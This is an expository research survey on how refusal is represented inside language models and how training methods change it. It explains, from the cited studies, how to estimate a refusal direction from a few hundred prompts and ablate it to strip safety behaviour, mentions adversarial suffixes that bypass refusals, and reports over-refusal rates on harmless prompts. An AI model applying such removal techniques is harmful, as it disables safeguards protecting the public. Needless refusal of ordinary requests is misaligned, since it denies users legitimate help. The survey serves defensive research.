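# Safety training methods and the internal mechanism of refusal in language models

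## How refusal is found and removed inside a model

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse requests for help with serious harm, with a short apology or an explanation, while still answering ordinary questions. In many openly available chat models, this behaviour depends heavily on a single direction in the model's internal state. Anyone with access to that state can estimate the direction from a few hundred example prompts and remove it. The model then refuses almost nothing but keeps nearly all of its other abilities. This is a practical worry for models whose weights are public, and for closed models if someone steals the weights.

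Developers train refusal in several quite different ways, which may not all produce the same structure inside the model. Comparing them requires some idea of what that structure is, how researchers find it, and what would count as a different one.

### Activations, layers and post-training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position the model holds a vector of numbers, its activation, and every layer updates that vector by adding something to it:

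new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream because each layer reads from it and adds to it rather than replacing it. Information that layer 10 adds is still available to layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers. A direction is an arrow in that 4,096-dimensional space, and an activation's component along it is a single number, the dot product of the activation with the arrow scaled to length one.

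Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a chat model. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then moves to preference training, in which it learns to favour better answers over worse ones. Reinforcement learning may follow. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used an open post-training recipe called Tülu 3. It introduces safety examples during SFT, and a round of preference training comes next. The later reinforcement learning stages of the model they followed add no safety data.

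Software wraps every user message in fixed marker tokens before a chat model processes it, and a few of them come after the instruction. The model generates the first word of its reply from the activation at the last of these tokens.

### Estimating the direction and taking it out

The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations, and subtracted one average from the other:

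r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

This estimate, called the difference in means, gives one candidate direction for each layer and each of several token positions, so the researchers had to choose among them. Using separate validation prompts, they picked the candidate whose removal suppressed refusal most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless ones. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where an intervention might only block the model from outputting particular words.

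Removal is directional ablation. Write r̂ for r scaled to length one. Then every activation x becomes

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

which is x minus its projection on r. The researchers apply this at all layers and positions, so nothing downstream can read any component along r.

The difference in means shows only that the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, which is not surprising. The interventions test whether the direction causes refusal. If removing the direction stops refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, then refusal depends on it.

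Both effects appeared in all 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3 8B, a typical case, 95% of replies to harmful requests contained a standard refusal phrase before the intervention and 1% did afterwards. A separate classifier rated 97% of the replies safe before and 15% after. The two measures can differ because a model can stop apologising without producing anything dangerous, or open with an apology and then comply. Fine-tuning the same model on harmful examples reduced refusal phrases to 0% and safe ratings to 8%.

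General ability mostly survived, with an average drop of under one percentage point across tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. The worst exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Some of its questions touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a model may well answer differently once refusal is removed, so the drop partly reflects that removal and is not clear evidence of damage to general ability.

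System prompts, the standing instructions that an operator puts before a conversation, can restore some caution in an edited model, at least in one model family. Arditi and colleagues tested a permanent version of the edit with 12 different system prompts. Attack success stayed near 77% on Qwen 7B, but on Llama-2 7B it averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

They also looked at where the direction comes from. For four pairs of base and chat models, they took the direction from the chat model and compared it with the base model's activations. Activations on harmful prompts also aligned with the direction in the base model, before any refusal training. Post-training seems to connect an existing representation to refusal rather than build a new one.

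### One direction or several

The size of r says nothing about how uniform the harmful prompts are. To see that, take each harmful prompt's activation, subtract the harmless mean, and stack the resulting shifts as the rows of a matrix M. The average row is r itself. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, summarises such a matrix by its stable rank:

stable rank = (sum of squares of all entries of M) ÷ (square of M's largest singular value)

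The square of the largest singular value is the most squared length that any single direction can account for. Stable rank is the total squared length divided by this amount.

Suppose two harmful prompts both shift a two-dimensional activation by (3, 0). The total squared length of the shifts is 9 + 9 = 18, and one direction accounts for all of it, so the stable rank is 1. The mean shift is also (3, 0), so ablating its direction removes both shifts completely.

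If one prompt instead shifts the activation by (3, 0) and the other by (0, 3), the total squared length is still 18, but no direction accounts for more than 9, so the stable rank is 2. The mean shift is (1.5, 1.5). Projecting (3, 0) onto it gives (1.5, 1.5), and subtracting that projection leaves (1.5, −1.5), whose squared length is 4.5, half the original 9. Half also remains for the other prompt.

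The stable rank can also be low when a minority of prompts point in a different direction. If nine prompts lie at (3, 0) and one at (0, 3), the total squared length is 90, the best single direction accounts for 81, and the stable rank is only 1.11. Ablating the mean direction removes about 99% of the squared length for the nine prompts but only about 1% for the tenth. If refusals of one unusual kind of request work differently, an average over many requests will barely show the difference.

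In OLMo 2 1B, a small model with published training stages, Labunets measured stable ranks between about 1 and 3 on sets of 60 harmful prompts. Ablation was weaker when the stable rank was higher. Labunets attributes the low ranks to training data in which refusals repeatedly open with the same words.

Research since 2025 has found that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, instead of by averaging. They kept the model's weights frozen and adjusted only the candidate direction. The search rewards a direction when ablating it suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal, and penalises it when ablating it alters answers to harmless prompts. The directions found this way removed refusal about as well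 as difference-in-means, with fewer side effects. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, ablating the difference-in-means direction cut the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the searched direction cut it to 51.4.

They then looked for whole regions of directions, called refusal cones. Each cone contains all non-negative mixtures of a few perpendicular directions, and every mixture must control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, and larger Qwen 2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones.

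Five perpendicular directions may not be five separate mechanisms, however. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one direction, a second, perpendicular direction also weakened in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the other's expression unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together progressively raised attack success, and four of them did better than the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no such gain, which suggests that those directions all reflect the same mechanism.

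This evidence is somewhat circular, because the search used target answers generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction and so may have missed mechanisms that behave differently. Intervening on a direction may also switch off refusal even if the model doesn't use that direction in normal operation. Wollschläger and colleagues partly tested this possibility by optimising meaningless text suffixes that weaken one of the independent directions through the input. These suffixes got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, close to what ablating that direction achieves.

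*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after sorting refusals into 11 kinds, including safety refusals, admissions that the model lacks an ability, and complaints that a request is too vague. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions are close together. Adding any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, yet ablation leaves several refusal components intact. The paper attributes this to a shared core plus features specific to each kind, which affect how the refusal sounds.

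### Recognising harm and declining to help

Difference-in-means compares harmful prompts, which the model refuses, with harmless ones, which it does not. The method cannot separate harmfulness from refusal because the two sets of prompts differ in both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, so accepted harmful requests sat near refused harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. A direction taken at the first position therefore tracks harmfulness, while one taken at the second tracks refusal. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine of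 about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, so they are nearly perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task where the two would have different effects. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". When the request was harmless, adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

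A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong raised a fair objection to this. A genuine refusal would decline the question, whereas "No" answers it, so perhaps the refusal direction only pushes the model towards negative words. The researchers largely agreed. They described the name as functional and the effect as shallow, in that the direction elicits tokens that convey refusal in context. The other half of the experiment, which used harmful requests, is more informative. The correct answer there was "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No", whereas a direction that encoded harmfulness would have pushed the model towards "Certainly".

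Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, suppress the refusal signal while the model still internally represents the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changes that representation. A training method could therefore change how a model recognises harm, how it declines, or the link between them, and a single estimate of r may not show which.

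### What it means for two models to differ inside

"A different mechanism" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

| What can differ | How to measure it | What it means for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Where the direction points | Cosine between the two models' directions | A direction borrowed from the other model removes less; a fresh estimate may work as well as ever |
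| How many directions there are | Stable rank, cone size, the effect of ablating several together | One ablation leaves part of the signal |
| Which layers and components carry them | Interventions at one site at a time | Intervening at the wrong site does little |
| Whether they back each other up | Ablate one and see whether the rest keep refusal going | Refusal persists until all of them are gone |
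| Whether the harmful capability exists | The quality of the answers once refusal is off | The model complies but has nothing useful to offer |

The two common measures of dimension describe different things. Stable rank describes how activations vary from prompt to prompt, while a cone describes which directions are enough to change behaviour. A model could therefore have a stable rank close to 1 and a cone of several dimensions.

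In the models Wollschläger and colleagues tested, ablating one independent direction already reduced refusal considerably, and ablating each further one reduced it more. The directions therefore seem to each contribute part of the refusal behavior rather than act as backups for one another. If each could produce refusal alone, ablating any one of them would change nothing.

Outside the usual architecture, the effect of an intervention can depend heavily on where it is made. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a model in which a component called time-mix passes information between tokens. Pushing on the residual stream left attack success unchanged at 47.5%. An equally strong push at the point where time-mix writes its output lowered it to 17.5%, compared with 82.5% for a random direction. Someone testing only the residual stream would have concluded that the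 model had no refusal direction to steer.

### When a cosine between two models means something

The first row of the table depends on cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Both vectors must use the same coordinates.

The coordinates of a model's activation space are not fixed in advance. If we rotated the entire space and adjusted every weight that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, the model would, small technicalities aside, give the same outputs. Its refusal direction would also rotate, so the cosine between the old and new directions could take any value. Roughly the same applies to two models trained from different random starting weights. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so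 a value near zero between independently trained models is almost no evidence about whether they refuse in the same way.

Models tuned from the same base start with the same weights, so they inherit the same internal coordinates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured how well these coordinates are preserved in four model families. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts, which is closely related to the refusal direction, turned by 17° to 34° under instruction tuning and by 30° to 35° under distillation, in which a base model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. Under distillation, directions built from labels unrelated to safety turned by comparable amounts. A cosine of 0.85 (about 32°) between a base model's direction and its successor's may therefore reflect general drift, and only a comparison with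 unrelated directions can show whether safety training had a specific effect.

Scaling also matters, because a few coordinates of the residual stream hold very large values and can dominate the result. Without rescaling, Tsatsos got cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 within one model family, depending on the prompts used for the estimate.

Which jailbreaks work on a model also depends on whether models share a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues gave identical safety training to 150 small models and compared which jailbreak prompts broke each of them. The patterns of success correlated at 0.984 between models tuned from the same pretraining run and at 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data. Changing the data as well lowered the correlation only to 0.779. The study did not measure refusal directions, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that comparing training methods across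 unrelated base models will pick up many differences that the methods did not cause. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) avoids this problem by computing cosines only between versions of the same model that differ in training objective.

Unrelated models can still be compared by fitting a map between their activation spaces. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* fits a linear map on paired activations, applies it to one model's refusal direction, and checks whether the result steers the other model. A flexible map might create a refusal direction that was not in the source model, so the paper repeats the test with a map that can only rotate, and uses random directions as a further control.

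### What a fair test of resistance needs

If a model trained with a new method still refuses under ablation, the method may not be the reason. When the ablated direction is transferred, meaning it was estimated from another model, rotation of the refusal direction can alone explain the result. If the true direction has rotated by an angle θ, ablating the old one leaves a share sin²θ of the squared signal, which is a quarter at 30° and all of it at 90°. The model may be just as fragile as before to ablation of a self-extracted direction, meaning one estimated from its own activations. Only a test with a self-extracted direction can therefore support a claim of resistance.

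If one method fails to find a usable refusal direction, the model may still have one. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large for the attack to work, while their gradient search still found usable directions. The usual selection step, from Arditi and colleagues, saves time by scoring candidates on the probability of a few typical opening tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If a model refuses in varied wording, that score could be misleading, and the model could look robust only because the search picked a poor direction. *COSMIC* (2025) instead identifies directions by the cosine similarity between activations. A careful study would try at least one such alternative alongside the standard method.

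The model also has to keep its general ability after the ablation. A model reduced to nonsense will not refuse, but it will not help anyone do harm either, so its low attack success rate does not show that its training worked. How much ability the model loses depends on the intervention. When Arditi and colleagues ablated r in Llama-3 8B, the model's prediction loss on its own typical answers rose from 0.195 to 0.213. Subtracting r instead suppressed refusal just as well but raised the loss to 0.441.

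A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests before the intervention has less refusal to lose than one that refuses 95%, so Labunets compared models only after each had reached a refusal rate of 60%. Counts of refusal phrases and judgements of harmful content can disagree widely, as they did for Llama-3 8B, so a result that rests on only one of them is hard to interpret.

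## Ordinary refusal training and the wording of refusals

Models are usually taught to refuse by supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with short refusals, which tend to sound alike. Kim and Kim (2026) report in *Refuse without Refusal* that most refusals in one public safety dataset open with a stock phrase and then give a reason. Labunets argues that this repetition helps explain why refusal ends up concentrated in so few directions. Labunets starts with the training loss on the first word of the reply and traces its effects back to the middle layers, where ablation works best.

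### What the loss on the first word does

A model chooses its first reply token by comparing the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The larger the dot product, the more probable the token. If the training answer begins with token r, the loss is −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability that the model gives to r. The gradient of this loss with respect to the activation is

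gradient = (average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities) − (output vector of r)

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards the output vector of r and away from those of the words the model currently predicts. If every refusal in the data starts with the "I" of "I'm sorry", training pushes the activations for a prompt about fraud and a prompt about explosives towards the same vector. The push weakens as the model learns, because the two terms of the gradient nearly cancel once r has almost all of the probability.

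Labunets measures the repetition with a matrix that has one row per training example and one column per vocabulary token. Each row has a 1 in the column of that example's first refusal token and 0 everywhere else. With N examples, the squares of all the entries add up to N. No row has two 1s, so the columns are perpendicular, and the largest squared singular value is just the number of examples that share the commonest opening. Dividing one by the other gives the lemma:

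stable rank of the first-token targets = 1 ÷ (share of the commonest opening)

If 80% of refusals open with the same token, the stable rank is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, however varied the other 20% are. Ten equally common openings give a stable rank of 10. If half the refusals start with "I" and every other refusal starts differently, the stable rank is still only 2, so a developer who adds rare phrasings without making the common one less frequent barely raises it.

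The lemma is exact, but it describes only the training targets. The gradients that reach the activations also depend on the model's current predictions and its output vectors. Suppose a model already opens almost every refusal with "I", and we train it on m other openings in equal shares. Every example then carries the same push away from "I", plus a push towards its own new opening. Measured over vocabulary tokens, the stable rank of these combined pushes is 2m ÷ (m + 1), which is 1.6 for four openings, about 1.9 for sixteen, and always below 2. Adding varied openings after the model has a fixed habit therefore spreads the gradients much less than the lemma alone suggests. The spread can shrink further if words like "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" have similar output vectors.

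To see how much variety survives, Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that OLMo 2 1B refuses with a reply starting with "I". Labunets paired each prompt with a refusal from a pool of between 1 and 16 phrases, all with different first words, and computed the gradients without training the model. The gradients' stable rank rose with the size of the pool. At the last layer it soon levelled off because the model's predictions stayed the same, but it grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5, depending on the pool, as the gradients propagated back to layer 7.

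Nothing guarantees this in general. If the layers in between acted on every prompt as one fixed linear map, the stable rank could change by at most a factor of the square of the map's condition number, which is the ratio of its greatest stretching to its least. Real layers act differently on each prompt because attention depends on the input. Labunets fitted the best shared map within the 20 main directions of the last-layer gradients, and it reproduced the layer 7 gradients with an error equal to 59% of their overall size, so a shared map explains them only in part.

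### Comparing the pushes with the refusal direction

Training changes weights and moves activations only indirectly, so a gradient with respect to an activation gives only a hypothetical shift. Labunets measured the actual shift by taking one tiny training step on the first token of an answer to each prompt, recording how the activation moved, and then restoring the weights. The experiment used seven sets of 60 prompts and three kinds of answer: the model's own refusals, the answers it gives after ablation, and random English words.

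At layer 7, training steps on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps on the other two kinds of answer moved them the opposite way. The stable ranks of the shifts were also close to those of the model's refusal activations, which were about 1 to 3. With 60 prompts, the stable rank could have been as high as 60, so the shifts were concentrated in a few directions. Those directions matched less well. The main axis of the shifts had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, and after the averages were subtracted, the overlap at layer 7 depended more on which prompts Labunets used than on whether the answers were refusals. At the last layer, however, refusals overlapped more than either of the other kinds of answer.

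These measurements fit the account but don't show where the refusal direction came from. Labunets made them on the finished chat model, which already had a working refusal direction in its middle layers. Any step that makes refusal more likely would probably act through that direction, whatever first created it. Supporting the causal claim would require changing the openings and checking whether the direction changes too.

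### Changing how refusals begin

Labunets did this in two ways. One kept the model frozen and varied the prompts. From a set of harmful prompts that the model refuses, Labunets built nine groups of 80. The number of different first tokens among a group's reference answers in the dataset ranged from 1 to 16. In groups with more first tokens, the model's refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and ablation raised the harmfulness of its answers by less. Ablation also lowered the refusal rate by less in these groups, but the difference was slight.

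A problem with this test is that the model's own refusals varied much less than the reference answers, so the groups differed mostly in which prompts they contained. Prompts that draw varied reference answers may well vary more in subject or phrasing, and that alone could spread out the activations.

Fine-tuning is the better test because it changes only the refusals and keeps the prompts the same. Labunets trained separate copies of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 refusal openings in equal shares. Each copy was tested at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions. More openings gave a higher stable rank, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and ablation removed less refusal.

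Labunets tracked the effect of ablation during training for two of the settings. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with 8 openings (22 of 40 questions) and by at most 0.375 with 16 openings (15 of 40). In both runs the effect peaked in a short window and then declined. The 60% checkpoints fall near that window, so they compare the settings at a point where ablation works close to its best, but developers do not stop training there. It is less clear how much the number of openings matters in a model trained to refuse nearly everything harmful.

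The setting is also artificial in other ways. These copies learned to refuse a school subject, and they started from a chat model that already refused some requests. The evidence covers only one small model family and English prompts. Labunets tested each direction on the same prompts used to estimate it, which favours the attacker. But Labunets tried only one direction at a time, which favours the defender, because a stable rank of 3 might stop that attack and barely slow someone who removes three directions. Labunets leaves attacks on several directions for later work and does not expect varied refusals to be a complete defence. I think the result is decent evidence that repeated openings make refusal easier to remove, but weak evidence that varied openings would protect a deployed model.

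### Released checkpoints from base model to chat model

Labunets's derivation covers only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and most chat models are trained further after that. The Allen Institute for AI has released its OLMo 2 1B model at every stage: the base model, the SFT model, a version trained with DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers), one from partway through reinforcement learning, and the final chat model. Labunets ran the same ablation on all five with 60 harmful prompts.

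The base model rarely refused, and ablation made almost no difference to how often it did. From SFT onwards, every version refused nearly all the prompts. The refusal direction hardly moved between the SFT model and the final model, and the stable ranks stayed much the same. But ablation removed clearly less refusal from the SFT model than from the later ones. Stable rank can't explain that difference, so something else must make the later models easier to attack.

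A larger model shows a similar gap. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two chat models built on Llama-3.1-8B, counting refusals by their opening phrases. Ablating each model's own refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 79% in the SFT model from the Tülu 3 recipe, and from 98% to 1% in Meta's fully trained Instruct model. The SFT model's direction was a reasonable estimate, since adding it made that model refuse every harmless request in the test, and ablating it in Meta's model cut refusals there to 36%. The SFT model seems to depend less on its direction than Meta's model does.

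These results give some reason to doubt that fine-tuning on stock refusals causes all of the concentration. They don't show that preference training or reinforcement learning causes the rest, because the OLMo versions differ in data and number of updates as well as in training objective, and Meta used a different recipe from Tülu 3.

Differences between models can also stay hidden until a later stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) followed six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. After SFT, they scored within a few points of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. Their refusal rates then diverged when they were trained with the same DPO recipe. Someone who looked only at the models before and after DPO could easily have thought DPO caused a difference that began in pretraining.

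### What stock phrases do to behaviour

Kim and Kim tested how the wording of refusals affects over-refusal. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, rewriting the safety answers in several ways while keeping the requests the same. They then asked each model harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process.

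After training on a fixed refusal statement followed by a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the questions in one such test set. It answered 55% when 15 different refusal statements replaced the fixed one, and 71% when it was trained on the reason alone. All three versions complied with 2% of the requests in a standard harmful set. But on a second harmful set, the version trained on reasons alone complied with 6%, compared with 2% for the others.

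In a variant with no refusal statement, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, and the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. The phrase has no connection to safety, yet it reduced the share of harmless questions answered nearly as much as an apology did. This agrees with Labunets's view that repetition matters apart from what the repeated words mean.

The probabilities for the first word show the same concentration. On harmful prompts, their entropy was 0.04 in the model trained on fixed statements, which put almost all the probability on one word, and 1.11 in the model trained on reasons alone, about the same as an even choice among three words.

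Training on varied wording made some models comply with more harmful requests. Mistral-7B complied with 1% of the requests in the standard harmful set after training on the fixed statement, but with 10% after training on the 15 variants. Kim and Kim did not estimate refusal directions, so their results cannot show whether the models trained on reasons alone would also resist ablation.

### Longer refusals that explain themselves

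In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested ablation on models trained with unusual refusals. "Abliteration" is a common name for the permanent version of directional ablation, which edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along the refusal direction. They reasoned that a short, formulaic refusal produces a concentrated signal in the activations, and that a longer, more varied one would spread the signal over many dimensions.

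Their training set pairs 4,289 harmful prompts with answers written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each answer starts with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses explicitly, and ends with a short ethical explanation. Another 5,711 ordinary examples help preserve general ability. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on this mixture and estimated new refusal directions from each fine-tuned model. They tried every candidate direction and kept the one that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The table gives refusal rates on 550 harmful questions, along with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

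| Model | Refusals trained on | Refusal rate, before → after ablation | MMLU, before → after | Coherent answers after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | 100% → 20.7% | 47.5 → 46.8 | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Extended | 100% → 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 93.1% → 15.1% | 65.6 → 64.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Extended | 100% → 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 | 98.7% |
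| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 93.8% → 13.6% | 60.9 → 59.6 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Extended | 100% → 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 | 96.2% |

Extended-refusal training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. It also gives users longer refusals than they may want. Ablation then harmed the extended-refusal models more than the originals in two of the three cases, lowering their MMLU scores by about five points. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become entangled with general ability. Qwen2.5-3B doesn't fit that reading very well, because it kept refusing after ablation and lost only half a point.

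### A different mechanism or a different way of saying no

Vulnerability drops sharply in all three models, but the cause is unclear. The experiment has no control group trained on the same 4,289 prompts with short refusals, so some of the benefit could come from the extra safety training rather than from the length of the answers. Extended refusals also begin by describing their topic, so their first words vary from prompt to prompt, as Labunets recommends. Short refusals with varied openings might work equally well.

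It also matters where the researchers estimated the direction. They used the tokens of the prompt, after which an ordinary chat model starts its reply with "I'm sorry". A model trained on extended refusals starts with a neutral overview and explicitly refuses several sentences later. That refusal could still depend on a single direction that becomes active only just before it. An estimate from the prompt would miss that direction, and the model would look robust.

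The scoring may also have counted some answers as refusals when they weren't. The judge, a larger Qwen model, labeled answers safe or unsafe, and the safe ones counted as refusals. If ablation removed the explicit refusal and left only the harmless overview, the answer could still be labeled safe. A second classifier gave similar rates, between 89% and 95%, but it also judged safety, so it can't rule out this error. The ambiguity hardly matters to a developer who only cares whether the model gives dangerous help, but it leaves the mechanism unclear.

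As internal evidence, Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average final-layer activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation shrank this distance by 26% to 38% in the original models and by 10% to 18% in the extended-refusal models. They conclude that the refusal signal is spread over more dimensions in the extended-refusal models, but they did not count dimensions or ablate several directions together. The smaller change could equally mean that the edit removed the wrong direction. Work by Zhao and colleagues on harmfulness and refusal also suggests that a model can distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally while complying with both.

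*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a core shared by different kinds of refusal, which suggests that new wording alone may not protect a model. Directions estimated from one dataset produced refusals full of moral judgements and professional disclaimers, while directions from others produced refusals about safety and illegality. With the safety direction ablated, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety, such as questions with missing information. But ablating a single direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal broadly across categories and models. An attacker who samples a wide enough range of refusals may therefore be able to suppress them despite differences in style.

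A more decisive test of extended refusals would estimate directions where the explicit refusal begins in the reply, and ablate several together. It would also run the same attack on a model trained on short refusals to the same prompts, and score separately whether each answer refuses and whether it gives any usable help.

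## Three training objectives compared on the same base models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tried to vary only the training objective, whose effect can't be isolated by comparing released chat models. They trained each of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that begin with a written chain of reasoning (reasoning SFT below), and a form of preference training called odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). They then compared the nine resulting models on their refusal directions, the components that produce refusal, and the effects of steering.

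### What differed between the training runs

Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions from the public dataset Alpaca and 4,000 harmful prompts with refusals from BeaverTails, another public dataset. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) assembled this set and had GPT-4o write a rationale for every example. The rationale explains what is wrong with a harmful request and why a refusal is justified, or why an ordinary request is safe and how to reach the answer. Reasoning SFT trains on the rationale followed by the answer, while ordinary SFT trains on the answer alone.

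ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, give its loss in a simple form:

ORPO loss = SFT loss on the preferred answer − λ log σ(log p(preferred) − log p(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, and the second shrinks as that answer becomes more probable than the rejected one. The full method compares odds, p ÷ (1 − p), instead of probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.1.

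They built the pairs by matching the 4,000 safety prompts against the original BeaverTails data, which gave a training set of 11,179 prompts. They don't mention any Alpaca prompts in this set. If it had none, every ORPO example concerned safety, compared with one in five SFT examples. Over three passes through the data, the ORPO models would then have trained on about 33,500 safety examples and the SFT models on 12,000.

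That considerably weakens the claim of matched data. The two kinds of SFT share the same loss and differ only in their training text, while any comparison with ORPO changes both the loss and the data, so no pair of methods isolates the objective. Nguyen and colleagues also switched on Qwen's thinking mode only for reasoning SFT. The experiment can show that different training recipes lead to different internals from the same starting weights, but not that the objective causes the difference.

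### Attack success and over-refusal

Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, which combines harmful requests with several jailbreak styles. A safety classifier judged the answers. They measured over-refusal by searching for refusal phrases in the replies to 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages.

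| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
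| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO had the lowest attack success throughout, although its lead over reasoning SFT on StrongREJECT in Qwen is well within the margin of error. Its larger share of safety data could explain much of this advantage. But ORPO also refused fewer harmless prompts than ordinary SFT in all three models, even though more safety data would normally be expected to increase over-refusal.

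Reasoning SFT helped a lot on StrongREJECT but barely on WildJailbreak, except in Gemma. Hu and colleagues saw a clearer benefit from the same kind of data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate on rephrased, translated and encoded harmful requests was 9.2% after ordinary safety SFT and 5.4% after reasoning SFT. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 30.2% and 6.6%.

Other evidence for ORPO is weaker. Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned an already safety-trained Llama on harmless tasks and measured how much of its resistance to jailbreaks remained. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, average attack success was 6.8% with ORPO and 8.5% with SFT, but on three other datasets the differences were within the margin of error. Their ORPO runs included unsafe answers as the rejected examples, so ORPO again had safety information that SFT lacked.

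### Where the refusal directions point

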